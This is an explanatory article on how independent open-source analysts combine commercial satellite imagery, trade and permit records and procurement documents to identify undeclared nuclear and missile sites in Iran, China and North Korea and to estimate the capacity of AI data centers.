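# How independent analysts use satellite images, trade records and documents to find weapons sites, sanctions evasion and AI data centers

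## Who the analysts are and what they work from

Open-source analysis is the study of hidden or poorly documented activity using material that anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. Analysts outside government buy satellite images from companies and compare them with customs data, company filings, building permits and tender notices. Since the early 2000s they have found nuclear plants, missile bases and smuggling networks this way, and since about 2024 they have used the same methods to study the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They call combining different kinds of sources *fusion*, and they use each source to check the others or fill in what they lack.

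*Secret China project revealed by satellite images to be nuclear propulsion system* (Rising and Tang, 2024) describes how researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used satellite images and purchasing documents to investigate a reactor project near Leshan, in the mountains of Sichuan in southwest China. They suspected that China was building the reactor to make plutonium or tritium for weapons. Satellite images from 2020 to 2023 showed demolished homes and new water intakes beside a nuclear research site, Base 909, but these would fit almost any large reactor. The documents showed that the institute that designs China's aircraft carriers had bought reactor equipment "intended for installation on a large surface warship", and contracts for steam generators and turbine pumps pointed to a pressurized water reactor of the kind navies use. The researchers dropped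 their first idea and concluded that China was building a land-based prototype of a reactor for an aircraft carrier.

The researchers needed the contracts to rule out a weapons reactor and the images to pick out a building. Jamie Withorne of the Oslo Nuclear Project, who reviewed the findings, thought it "likely" that the project was at Base 909, but still said only that it "could potentially" be in that building.

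### The groups

University centers such as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, at the Middlebury Institute, teach this kind of analysis as well as doing it. The center describes itself as the largest nongovernmental organization in the United States devoted solely to nonproliferation research and teaching. Middlebury is closing the institute's degree programs by summer 2027 but will keep the center running.

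Policy institutes do much of the other work on weapons. At the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, Hans Kristensen has spent more than 20 years counting nuclear warheads from budget documents, treaty data, Freedom of Information Act requests and satellite images. In *Eyes in the Sky*, his colleague Korda (2026) recalls a rare chance to check that work against an official figure. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert S. Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads for the US stockpile when the Obama administration declassified the real number, 5,113. The United States publishes far more budget and treaty paperwork than China or North Korea does, so estimates for those countries are unlikely to be as accurate.

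The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) runs a project on North Korea called Beyond Parallel, and the Institute for Science and International Security follows uranium enrichment programs, including Iran's at Natanz. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, lists both among the institutions active in this field. It also suggests judging a group's skill roughly by whether it can process raw satellite data itself or has to work from images that others have processed.

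Sanctions researchers start from trade records. C4ADS in Washington and two London organizations, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) and the Open Source Centre, trace goods, ships and shell companies, and use satellite images to check where a ship really was.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, opened a public database of data centers in November 2025. At launch it held 13 large US sites, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put at about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered to customers worldwide. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also uses satellite images to model the industry. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning as they can Epoch AI's, because it sells the model to companies and does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth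 with Satellite Imagery*.

Newsrooms publicize analysts' findings and sometimes supply the first lead. The Middlebury team gave its Leshan findings exclusively to the Associated Press, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* credits the New York Times with first alerting the group to Amazon data centers in Mississippi.

Korda writes that most nongovernmental experts, himself included, are self-taught, and it can take years to learn where to look and what to look for.

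### What satellite images show, and what they cost

Commercial satellite imagery means pictures of the ground that private companies and civil space agencies sell or give away. Its most important property is resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller width gives a sharper picture. A building 100 m long spans ten pixels at 10 m resolution and two hundred at 50 cm.

At a resolution of 10 m, an analyst can see changes to land and little else. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites take images at this resolution. In one from October 14, 2024, the Federation of American Scientists could make out the perimeter of a new data center site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a dark line inside it, but it needed a sharper image from a month later to identify the line as a road under construction. Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 to work out when land was cleared and when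 buildings appeared, because the images are free, frequent and current.

Moving to a resolution of about 3 m mainly helps analysts date changes on the ground. Planet, an American company, runs a fleet of small satellites that, according to NASA Earthdata, can image the Earth's entire land surface every day at that resolution. A truck is still only a few pixels long, but an analyst who notices an excavation can look back through the archive to find roughly when the digging began. The trade site Geoawesome says such subscriptions start at under $30,000 a year. Korda writes that some fleets now cover the whole globe daily at 50 cm. That goes well beyond NASA's description of Planet's satellites, in which only the 3 m fleet covers all land daily and the 50 cm satellites can return to any chosen place up to ten times a day.

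Objects become recognizable at a resolution of around one meter. Korda explains that an analyst can spot an aircraft on a runway at that resolution but cannot tell its type, and that people are visible at 25 cm. The Federation of American Scientists sets the working threshold for data centers at 50 cm, which is enough to pick out substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling towers. Epoch AI wants 30 cm or better to count the fans on a single cooling unit.

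Buyers usually pay by the square kilometer, with a minimum area, and pay more for a new picture than for one already in the archive. The prices below come from the lists of three resellers, LandInfo (2026), SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) and SkyWatch's *Planet*. The smallest bill is the price per square kilometer multiplied by the minimum area.

| Image | Archive price | New-image price | Smallest bill, archive / new |
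|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm optical, Planet (SkyWatch) | $10 per km² | $12 per km² | $250 / $300 |
| 50 cm optical color, Vantor (LandInfo) | $15 per km² | $25 per km² | $375 / $625 |
| 30 cm optical color, Vantor (LandInfo) | $25.50 per km² | $32.50 per km² | $638 / $813 |
| 30 cm optical color, Airbus (LandInfo) | $22.50 per km² | $32.50 per km² | $563 / $3,250 |
| 41–50 cm radar, Umbra (SkyFi) | $950 per scene | $950 per scene | $950 / $950 |
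| 25 cm radar, Umbra (SkyFi) | $3,250 per scene | $3,250 per scene | $3,250 / $3,250 |

The final bill is often higher. Geopera, a vendor, estimates in its guide *How Much Does Satellite Imagery Cost in 2026?* that processing fees add 30 to 80% at most providers, and LandInfo charges 80% extra for fresh 30 cm images of some high-demand places. But LandInfo also lists educational discounts of 30 to 50%, and Bellingcat's *Apollo Mapping*, part of a toolkit for investigators, gives a typical price of only $6 per km² for 70 cm images from the Chinese Jilin-1 satellites.

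A small institute can therefore afford a picture of a site it already knows about, but searching a large area costs far more. Photographing an area the size of Iceland, roughly 100,000 km², once at 50 cm resolution would cost about $1.2 million at Planet's list price. So analysts search on free or 3 m images, or wait for a tip from a person, group or government about where to look, and then order the sharp image.

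All the optical images in the table need sunlight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. In synthetic aperture radar, a computer combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path into one sharp image. Analysts can also compare two radar passes over the same ground to calculate what changed between them. Korda gives the example of a road that looks ordinary in an optical image, while the radar comparison shows that something, perhaps construction or heavy vehicles, disturbed its surface between the two dates. The sharpest commercial radar images now rival optical ones; *Eyes Wide Open* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2024) reproduces one from the company Umbra at 16 cm resolution.

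Thermal sensors record the heat objects give off, which could help an analyst tell a running plant from an idle one. Little infrared imagery is sold commercially, and O'Connor and Curlee list it among the market's gaps. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center has started operating, but a drone needs a pilot within range of the site, and few closed countries would allow that.

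### What the records contain

A shipment record is a customs or cargo entry that lists the goods, the sender, the receiver, the date and often the value. A company registry lists a firm's address, its directors and, in some countries, its owners. A researcher who combines the two may find that the buyer of a sensitive component shares an office with a firm already under sanctions. Ships also broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). SkyFi sells a year of AIS data on up to 500 vessels for $25,725, and on all vessels for $257,250. Much of this information comes from the people under investigation, who can misdescribe a shipment or switch off a ship's transmitter.

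Permits matter most for data centers, at least in the United States, where many local governments post them online. Nearly every data center has diesel generators for emergencies, and because these pollute the air, the owner normally needs an air quality permit. Epoch AI explains that an analyst can learn the number of generators and the capacity of each from this permit. The application may also contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. A permit describes what the owner plans to build, which may change.

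Builders sometimes exceed their permits. The Federation of American Scientists compared permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, with aerial photographs from spring 2025 and found 35 turbines. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and the analysts counted 12 in a satellite image from that October. Somebody had hired an airplane to take the aerial photographs, but a sharp satellite image would also have shown the extra turbines.

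Institutions publish procurement notices when they want to buy something or have bought it. The notices name the buyer and the item and often give technical specifications. Even a secret project can produce such notices, as the Leshan reactor did, because suppliers have to know what the customer wants.

### From national technical means to commercial satellites

States did this kind of work first. The United States began using reconnaissance satellites in 1960 and classified their images. Cold War arms control treaties relied on *national technical means*, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors for monitoring other states. The treaties never defined the term, but they barred the parties from interfering with each other's sensors. Ulrich and colleagues think the vagueness was intentional, since it left each side some freedom in how it watched the other.

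Civilians got their first satellite images from government programs such as America's Landsat and France's SPOT. ABC News used these images to confirm the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but the satellites were few and their images were hard for non-experts to obtain, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. A 1992 US law allowed the Commerce Department to license private imaging satellites, and O'Connor and Curlee date the first American companies to the next two years. One of them, Space Imaging, launched Ikonos in September 1999 and began selling images with a resolution of about one meter. For the first time, private buyers could order images sharp enough to show individual buildings and aircraft at a military site, within limits that the US government set and has since loosened.

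Governments still have better sensors, as well as intercepted communications, informants and negotiated inspections, which no think tank can buy. But they have lost control over disclosure. When outside researchers published images of new missile silo fields in China in 2021, US Strategic Command all but confirmed the finding on Twitter within days. According to Good Authority, the command had probably known about the fields long before. It may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a harder line on Beijing.

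### AI chips, power and data centers

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using an enormous quantity of text or other data, and the work is mostly arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI needed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. The H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI takes as its standard. At that rate, one H100 would take some 8,000 years to train Grok 4, and a hundred thousand would take about a month, though training would take longer in practice. A developer therefore needs many thousands of such chips to train a model of this size in a useful time.

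Companies use different chips, so analysts convert chip counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divide by the peak speed of an H100. A site with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, counts as 100,000 H100e. The unit does not account for differences in memory and networking, which also affect how well a site can train models.

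Electricity sets the other limit. Nvidia's current standard cabinet is slightly taller than a person, holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generation, 2.5% of China's and 90% of Britain's, so Epoch AI expects most of the building to happen in a handful of countries. Analysts rank individual sites by IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

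Nearly all that electricity becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, beside the halls or on their roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts disagree about how much they can conclude from such photographs. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips, and the power they consume, are difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that optical satellites cannot see processors indoors, but says the images are good enough to verify construction and roughly estimate capacity.

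The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. Chips are too small for satellites to track, so analysts estimating how many reach China have to rely mainly on shipment records, company registries, court files and accounts from people in the trade.

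## Finding undeclared missile and nuclear sites in satellite images

Outside analysts mostly find hidden sites in two ways. In a tip-led search, somebody names a town or a valley and the analyst searches images of the surrounding area. In a signature-led search, the analyst has no location and scans large areas for a *signature*, a set of visible features that tends to mark one kind of facility. Analysts found the uranium plant at Natanz, in Iran, by following a tip, and China's new missile silo fields by looking for a signature. In North Korea they have needed both methods, and the work has taken decades.

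### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, announced that Iran had secret nuclear sites near Natanz and Arak, and gave rough locations. Two analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security then looked for the sites in satellite images. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) describes how they searched the archive of DigitalGlobe, an American satellite company, and found an image of the Natanz site from September 16, 2002. They released it that December, and CNN reported the story on December 12. They also located the Arak site, which looked like an unfinished plant for making heavy water, a material that one type of reactor needs.

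The opposition group had described Natanz as a fuel fabrication plant, which makes reactor fuel from uranium. Albright and Hinderstein (2002), in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, thought this unlikely and judged that the site "possibly" held a plant for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. The buildings best fit gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The correction mattered because slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, but highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. Later accounts overstated what the group had revealed. Lewis (2004), in *Iranian Enrichment Facility at Natanz*, quotes a Reuters article that credited the group with exposing a massive underground enrichment site.

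The September image showed two unfinished halls, each about 190 by 170 m with very thick walls, and a smaller building next to both. Iran was building all three below ground level, with a road leading down to them. Albright and Hinderstein argued that the most likely reason for burying such a plant was to protect it from air attack. The vehicle tunnel also seemed to have a shape that would keep a bomb from hitting the plant directly. Six large buildings with almost no openings in their roofs stood nearby, inside a high-security fence.

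None of this showed a centrifuge, and it is unclear how much the analysts could have concluded from the image alone. In their December statement, Albright and Hinderstein credited their own assessment and "confidential sources" without saying what each had contributed. The analysts could see that the walls were thick, but the figure of more than two meters came from US officials through press reports.

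By March 2003 they had also used the size of the halls to estimate the plant's possible output. The two large halls covered a little over 60,000 m². At roughly one square meter per centrifuge, they could hold about 50,000 machines. If each machine did up to 5 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, the plant could reach 250,000 SWU a year. Fueling the 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power Iran said it wanted would take about 600,000 SWU a year, while 10,000 SWU would be enough for three bombs a year. The analysts took only the floor area from the images and had to assume the rest. Press reports at the time mentioned just 5,000 centrifuges, which the analysts thought might be an interim goal.

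The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, had been trying to visit Natanz since before the image was published. Iran canceled a visit planned for December 2002. Its agreement with the agency did not yet require it to open the site, because that duty began only six months before nuclear material entered a new plant. Senior IAEA officials visited on February 21, 2003. They found about 160 centrifuges in the fenced complex, running without uranium, and parts for another thousand. The visit provided *ground truth*, reliable direct knowledge that analysts can use to check an estimate, and confirmed Albright and Hinderstein's correction to the tip.

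They were also lucky with the date of the image. Lewis compared a 2002 picture of the site with one from July 2004. By then, Iran had covered the halls with earth and put a small building over the entrance to the ramp. An analyst with only the 2004 image would have seen far less.

### Yumen, Hami and Ordos

A missile silo is a vertical shaft in the ground from which a missile can launch. For decades China had about 20 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In 2021 analysts found sites for about 300 more.

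Korda traces the discovery to a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. His colleague Hans Kristensen matched features in the video to satellite images and located a missile training area of about 1,000 km² near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia. Analysts learned there what a Chinese silo looks like under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* follows the building of one silo. Workers began preparing the ground in July 2019. By early August they had dug a deep hole six meters wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 meters across. A month later the hole was covered by a shelter shaped like a large garage, which workers removed once the silo was complete.

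China built the first four silos at Jilantai under solid shelters. In early 2021 it put up inflatable domes, like those that cover tennis courts in winter, over ten more probable silos. The domes keep out sandstorms and cold that would crack fresh concrete, and they hide the silos from satellites, but they also made the silos much easier to find. A dome covers about 4,100 m², or about 450 pixels in a 3 m resolution image, while the hole underneath is only about five pixels across.

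Decker Eveleth, a former fellow of the James Martin Center, found the same domes near Yumen, in the desert of Gansu province. *Chinese ICBM Silos*, by Lewis and Eveleth, reported 120 silos under construction. It does not explain how Eveleth chose where to look, but he had already worked on a list of China's missile units and their bases. The terrain would also have narrowed the search, since a silo field like this needs hundreds of square kilometers of flat, empty land.

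Eveleth worked with Planet's near-daily images at 3 m resolution. A sharper image covers only about 30 square miles, and the analysts estimated that the shelters were spread over about 700 square miles, so they would have needed more than 20 sharp images to cover the field even after locating it. Lewis and Eveleth think nobody could have found and mapped it that way. In the wider Planet images, they could see that each shelter stood about 3 km from its nearest neighbor and that trenches, probably for communications cables, ran from each of several possible launch control centers to ten silos.

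The analysts used archived satellite images to date the construction. They first said it had begun after February 2021, then rechecked older images, found work they had overlooked and moved the start to March 2020. Most of the building had still happened in the few months before they published. The Federation of American Scientists later pointed out that the first 11 shelters at Yumen were solid, which may be why the analysts missed them.

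Less than a month later, Korda found a second field near Hami, 380 km to the northwest. Much less was visible there than at the first field. In the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, he and Kristensen counted 14 domes and 19 patches of cleared ground. They projected from the outline of the grid that the field would eventually have about 110 silos.

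Analysts can estimate how many silos a field will hold from its outline and the spacing between silos. In a triangular grid with spacing *d*, each silo takes up (√3/2) × *d*² of ground, or about 7.8 km² when *d* is 3 km. The Federation of American Scientists measured the Hami field at roughly 800 km² in 2021, enough room for about 100 silos, which is close to the projection of 110. The calculation assumes that China would fill the whole grid, which it did. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 110 silos at Hami in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*.

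A third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, came to light in August. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, credit the find to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which is part of the US Air Force's university, so this discovery came from inside government. The silos were 3 km apart, as in the first two fields, but their domes were round instead of rectangular, each silo had its own fence, and the layout was looser.

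The table compares what analysts could see in 2021 with figures for 2026 from Kristensen and colleagues, who call the Ordos field Yulin.

| Field | First published | Visible at the time | Silos, 2026 | Area, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | June 30, 2021 | About 120 silos under construction | 120 | 1,110 km² |
| Hami | July 26, 2021 | 14 domes, 19 cleared sites | 110 | 1,030 km² |
| Ordos (Yulin) | August 12, 2021 | At least 29 sites, 13 with domes | 90 | 830 km² |

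In the summer of 2021, the case still rested on the domes, and nobody could see through them clearly. The company Capella Space took a radar image of one at Yumen that July, but analysts could make out little except the frame of its airlock and signs of activity in the middle. They got better evidence when China took the domes down, removing more than 40 by November. New images of Yumen showed what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound, with small buildings around it and an access road with turns wide enough for missile trucks. The same features had appeared at Jilantai.

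The Federation of American Scientists called the silos in China "suspected" and warned its readers about confirmation bias. It had also checked a site with similar but shorter spacing and found in sharper images that the structures were for wind turbines. China has barely acknowledged the silo fields but has not denied building them.

### Are the silos full?

Analysts cannot tell how many missiles China has by counting its silos. Lewis and Eveleth differed in their post on whether China was building more silos than missiles. Eveleth was neutral, but Lewis leaned strongly toward the view that it was, and that it would move the missiles around so that an attacker would have to aim at every silo.

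Lewis had in mind an American plan from the late 1970s to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile, which people called a shell game. Lewis and Eveleth found that the layout at Yumen looked much more like the American plan than like other Chinese missile bases. China had reportedly studied the American idea in the 1980s and then built fake silos, shallow holes that looked like real ones. This history and the similar layout suggest that China may be planning its own shell game, but they don't prove what it means to put in the silos. The Federation of American Scientists listed several other reasons to build so many, including faster launch, balance between fixed and mobile missiles, a location beyond the reach of American conventional missiles, and prestige.

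The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2021 that China's ICBMs carried about 185 warheads. If China put a single-warhead missile in each of the roughly 250 new silos then known, the total could rise to 415. With three warheads on each missile, it could pass 875.

Satellite images since then have not settled the matter. Between April and May 2024, camouflage covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues judge that the covers were too low for crews to load missiles under them, and link them to repairs of faulty silo lids. US intelligence had blamed the faulty lids on corruption. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with DF-31-class missiles. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial images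 to corroborate this, and suggested that the Pentagon might be relying on informants or intercepted communications. By July 2026 the team had checked several kinds of images from several companies and still had not seen widespread loading.

That is only weak evidence against the Pentagon's claim. A crew can load a missile between two satellite passes, and analysts have only occasionally seen what looked like loading, as at Jilantai in 2021. Kristensen and colleagues also find that they can reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. Their own estimate of 620 includes a significant number of warheads for missiles that China is still fielding, which limits its value as an independent check on the Pentagon's total.

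If the Pentagon is right, a little under a third of the 320 silos hold missiles. This would fit Lewis's shell game and an unfinished deployment equally well. Construction continues at all three fields. The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese ICBM launchers but only 400 missiles, which Kristensen and colleagues take as a sign that China may still be making missiles for the new launchers. Lewis and Eveleth expected the silos to hold the DF-41, which can carry several warheads, but they seem to have been wrong about the missile. At a parade in September 2025, China showed a canister marked "DF-31BJ". The "J" probably stands for *jing*, or "well", a word the Chinese military uses for silos.

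### North Korea's missile bases

North Korea keeps its missiles on mobile launchers, so its bases do not need silos. Most of the bases are in narrow, dead-end mountain valleys and have few large buildings or paved roads. The launchers are kept in tunnels. In November 2018, CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* reported that researchers had located 13 of an estimated 20 such bases. Other reports have described individual bases, including Sakkanmol (2018), Sino-ri (2019), Yongnim (2024) and Sinpung-dong (2025).

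Over the years, defectors and journalists named more than 65 places as missile bases. Some of these were actually bases for air defense missiles or rocket launchers. Sources also sometimes identified a base by the nearest city or county, so the same base appeared under several names, and reports that copied each other seemed to confirm each other. Joseph Bermudez, the lead analyst, began his study in 1985 and has interviewed defectors and officials around the world. He and his colleagues narrowed the claims to 15 to 20 bases. Readers can check the images but not the interviews, and CSIS warns that some of the information may be wrong.

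The bases have recognizable features, though they are subtle. Crews arm and fuel missiles in a hardened shelter that a launcher can drive through, and there are usually tunnel entrances further up the valley. The researchers examined 16 sharp images of Sangnam-ni, a base that a South Korean official had named to reporters in 1999. They measured two openings beside the shelter at about 9 by 6 m, apparently too small for the launchers of the missile they believed the base held. They also found two possible entrances higher up that were 10 to 13 m wide, which would be large enough, but they couldn't confirm them because of shadow on the steep slope. They chose images for publication from winter and spring, when leaves don't block the view.

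North Korea has made its missile sites harder to find by planting trees and bushes over the entrances. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* (2025) compares images of Sinpung-dong, 27 km from the Chinese border, taken over several decades. A declassified American spy photograph from 1984 shows only farming and logging in the valley. Building began around 2004, and the tunnel entrances and missile shelters are easy to see in commercial images from 2011 and 2014. By October 2024 the plants had covered them. The researchers knew where to look because they had the older images and the layout resembled the base at Yongnim.

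The analysts are much less sure what is inside the base. CSIS thinks it probably holds six to nine launchers for ICBMs, but has not confirmed the type of missile and has no reliable information about the unit there. Two open structures with earth banks around them looked at first like tunnel entrances, then like possible emergency launch sites. They have not changed since 2014 and may be unfinished warehouses.

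The first CSIS report caused an argument about the word "undeclared". It came out five months after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore, and the New York Times took the bases as evidence of a "great deception". South Korea's presidential spokesman rejected this. He said of Sakkanmol that North Korea "has never promised to shut down this missile base" (Euronews, 2018) and that no agreement required North Korea to declare it (The Korea Times, 2018). He added that the base was for short-range missiles and that intelligence agencies were already watching it with military satellites. The Singapore statement did not cover missiles at all (CNN, 2018). 38 North's *The New York Times’ Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) adds that the CSIS researchers had never claimed that North Korea was cheating.

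CSIS replied in its report on Sangnam-ni, *Undeclared North Korea*, by citing ten United Nations Security Council resolutions that ban North Korea from developing and testing ballistic missiles. It had also argued from the start that a final disarmament deal would presumably have to include the bases. Both points are good reasons to pay attention to them. But the resolutions don't show that North Korea was deceptive, because it can break a ban on missiles without having promised anyone a list of bases. Iran was in a similar position at Natanz in 2002, when it had no duty yet to let inspectors in. Analysts who find a site in an image still need the text of an agreement to show that the government had to declare it.

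### What made the sites visible

The sites at Natanz and in the Chinese deserts were hard to hide because they were so large. Each of the main halls at Natanz covered more than three hectares, and each Chinese silo field covers more than 800 km². The builders also worked in the open for months or years before they could cover anything up, while satellites passed overhead. Analysts had a poorer view of North Korea's valleys, but Sinpung-dong took ten years to build, and one clear winter image from that period can be more useful than a dozen recent ones.

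Analysts found the silos mainly because China repeated the same design. Once they had understood one dome at Jilantai, they could recognize hundreds elsewhere. Kristensen and colleagues write that Chinese military bases in general now follow set designs and dimensions, which makes each new one easier to identify. The training area may soon provide another recognizable design. The War Zone reported in July 2026 that China had built a new pattern of hardened structures with retractable roofs at a missile test and training base in Inner Mongolia, which analysts could recognize if China builds it elsewhere.

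A small plant in an ordinary building would offer none of this. Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2003 that Iran could build a small centrifuge plant fairly quickly and that it would be extremely difficult to detect. They estimated that several thousand machines could make enough material for three bombs a year. At one square meter each, the machines would need about as much floor space as a single dome at Yumen, and without a tip an analyst would have no reason to single out the building.

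## Working out what a site is for, and how analysts have got it wrong

A large fenced building that stays warm in winter could be an enrichment plant, an arms factory or a textile mill. To choose between them, an analyst lists the explanations that fit, works out what else they would expect to see if each were true, and looks for a feature that would rule one out. The fence doesn't help much, because all three might have one.

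Reactors are fairly easy to identify because they release so much heat. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the agency saw steam and melted river ice where North Korea's new light water reactor discharges its cooling water, and concluded that the reactor had started up. A centrifuge plant releases far less heat, and specialists argued for years over whether a hall near Pyongyang was one.

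### Kangson

In May 2018 the Washington Post, citing work by David Albright, reported that North Korea had a secret enrichment site "believed to be called Kangsong". Further reports in June corrected US intelligence's name for the site to Kangson. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes how Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the James Martin Center worked out a location from the name. US intelligence often names North Korean sites after nearby towns, and the steel town of Chollima was called Kangson under Japanese rule. The team searched the area, eliminated other candidates, and found that only one large facility never appeared in state footage of leaders visiting local factories.

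A US government source then told The Diplomat that this was the site US intelligence called Kangson. That confirmed which building the Americans meant, but did not independently prove what it was for. American analysts had noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

The main hall measures about 50 by 110 m and stands inside a wall a kilometer long, with apartment blocks and a monument nearby. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, its roof was bare while snow covered the roofs around it. An image from April 2002 shows the hall under construction, soon after the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had helped North Korea with centrifuges. Nearly all of this evidence would also fit an arms factory. The Diplomat called the site an enrichment plant without qualification, although Lewis told the magazine that "we can’t say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment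 plant". The Middlebury Institute called it a "suspected" plant. Within weeks, 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) objected that The Diplomat's article offered little tangible evidence of enrichment.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, made a more detailed case against the enrichment claim in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). He agreed that the hall was big enough for an enrichment plant, with room for 5,000 to 6,000 P-2 centrifuges, the type Khan supplied. But he thought it was more likely a workshop that made centrifuge parts. The table lists his main points and the warm roof, which fits both explanations.

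| Feature | If it enriches uranium | If it makes centrifuge parts | What observers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in winter | Expected | Expected | Snow melts on the roof |
| Air conditioning units | Essential | Not essential | None visible |
| Height of main hall | About 6 m is enough | Often higher | Higher than 6 m |
| Heavy upper floor | Unusual, since centrifuges stand on heavy concrete pads | Suitable for workshops | Windows suggest there is one |
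| Cylinders of uranium gas | 40 to 60 transfers a year | None | Governments watching the site reported none |

These features are better evidence than a wall or a monument, because the two explanations predict different things about them. But a missing feature is evidence only if observers would have seen it had it been there. Sixty transfers a year is little more than one a week, and a commercial satellite could easily miss them all. Heinonen answered that governments presumably watch the site much more closely. Even so, The Diplomat had noted an opening in the hall large enough for trucks, so crews may have been able to unload indoors.

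Albright also had doubts. Oman Observer's *Clandestine North Korea sites could complicate denuclearisation efforts* reports that he saw "anomalies" that kept him from being highly confident, and that a source familiar with US intelligence said the evidence was not conclusive.

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009, and it has been cautious in describing Kangson. Its first report to mention the site, in September 2020, began the key sentence with "If the Kangson complex is a centrifuge enrichment facility", according to Daily Sabah. That November its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had been "a bit more prudent" at first but now considered the site relevant, according to *IAEA suspects Kangson facility of enriched uranium production*. In an August 2024 report, the IAEA still said only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the enrichment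 plant at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. It also said that workers had built an annex beside the main hall between February and April.

### What North Korea's photographs changed

On September 13, 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges at an unnamed site. The outline of the outer walls in one photograph matched the new annex at Kangson, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). An arms factory could also have added an annex that spring, but would not have filled it with centrifuges.

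Not everyone accepted the match. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, had toured the enrichment hall at Yongbyon in 2010 and could tell that the photographs showed a different hall. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), he and Robert Carlin judged that it was almost certainly outside Yongbyon, but said the Kangson identification was disputed. In Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024), Heinonen said that the partitions in the new annex suited offices and storerooms better than centrifuges. Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* found good reason to favor Kangson, but reported that some still believed Kim had been at Yongbyon or somewhere else.

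The IAEA had changed its language by June 2025, when Grossi referred to "the Kangson enrichment plant" while describing a similar new building at Yongbyon. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) also found the new building comparable to Kangson in footprint, design and security, but that November it still wrote about the "suspected facility at Kangson".

Kim visited the new plant on June 3, 2026, and state media again published photographs. Days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, Grossi spoke of the "ongoing operation of enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon". In a later report, covered by Egypt Independent, the IAEA found signs that the Kangson annex had begun operating in January, and concluded from the June photographs that the new Yongbyon building has centrifuges on both its upper and lower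 floors.

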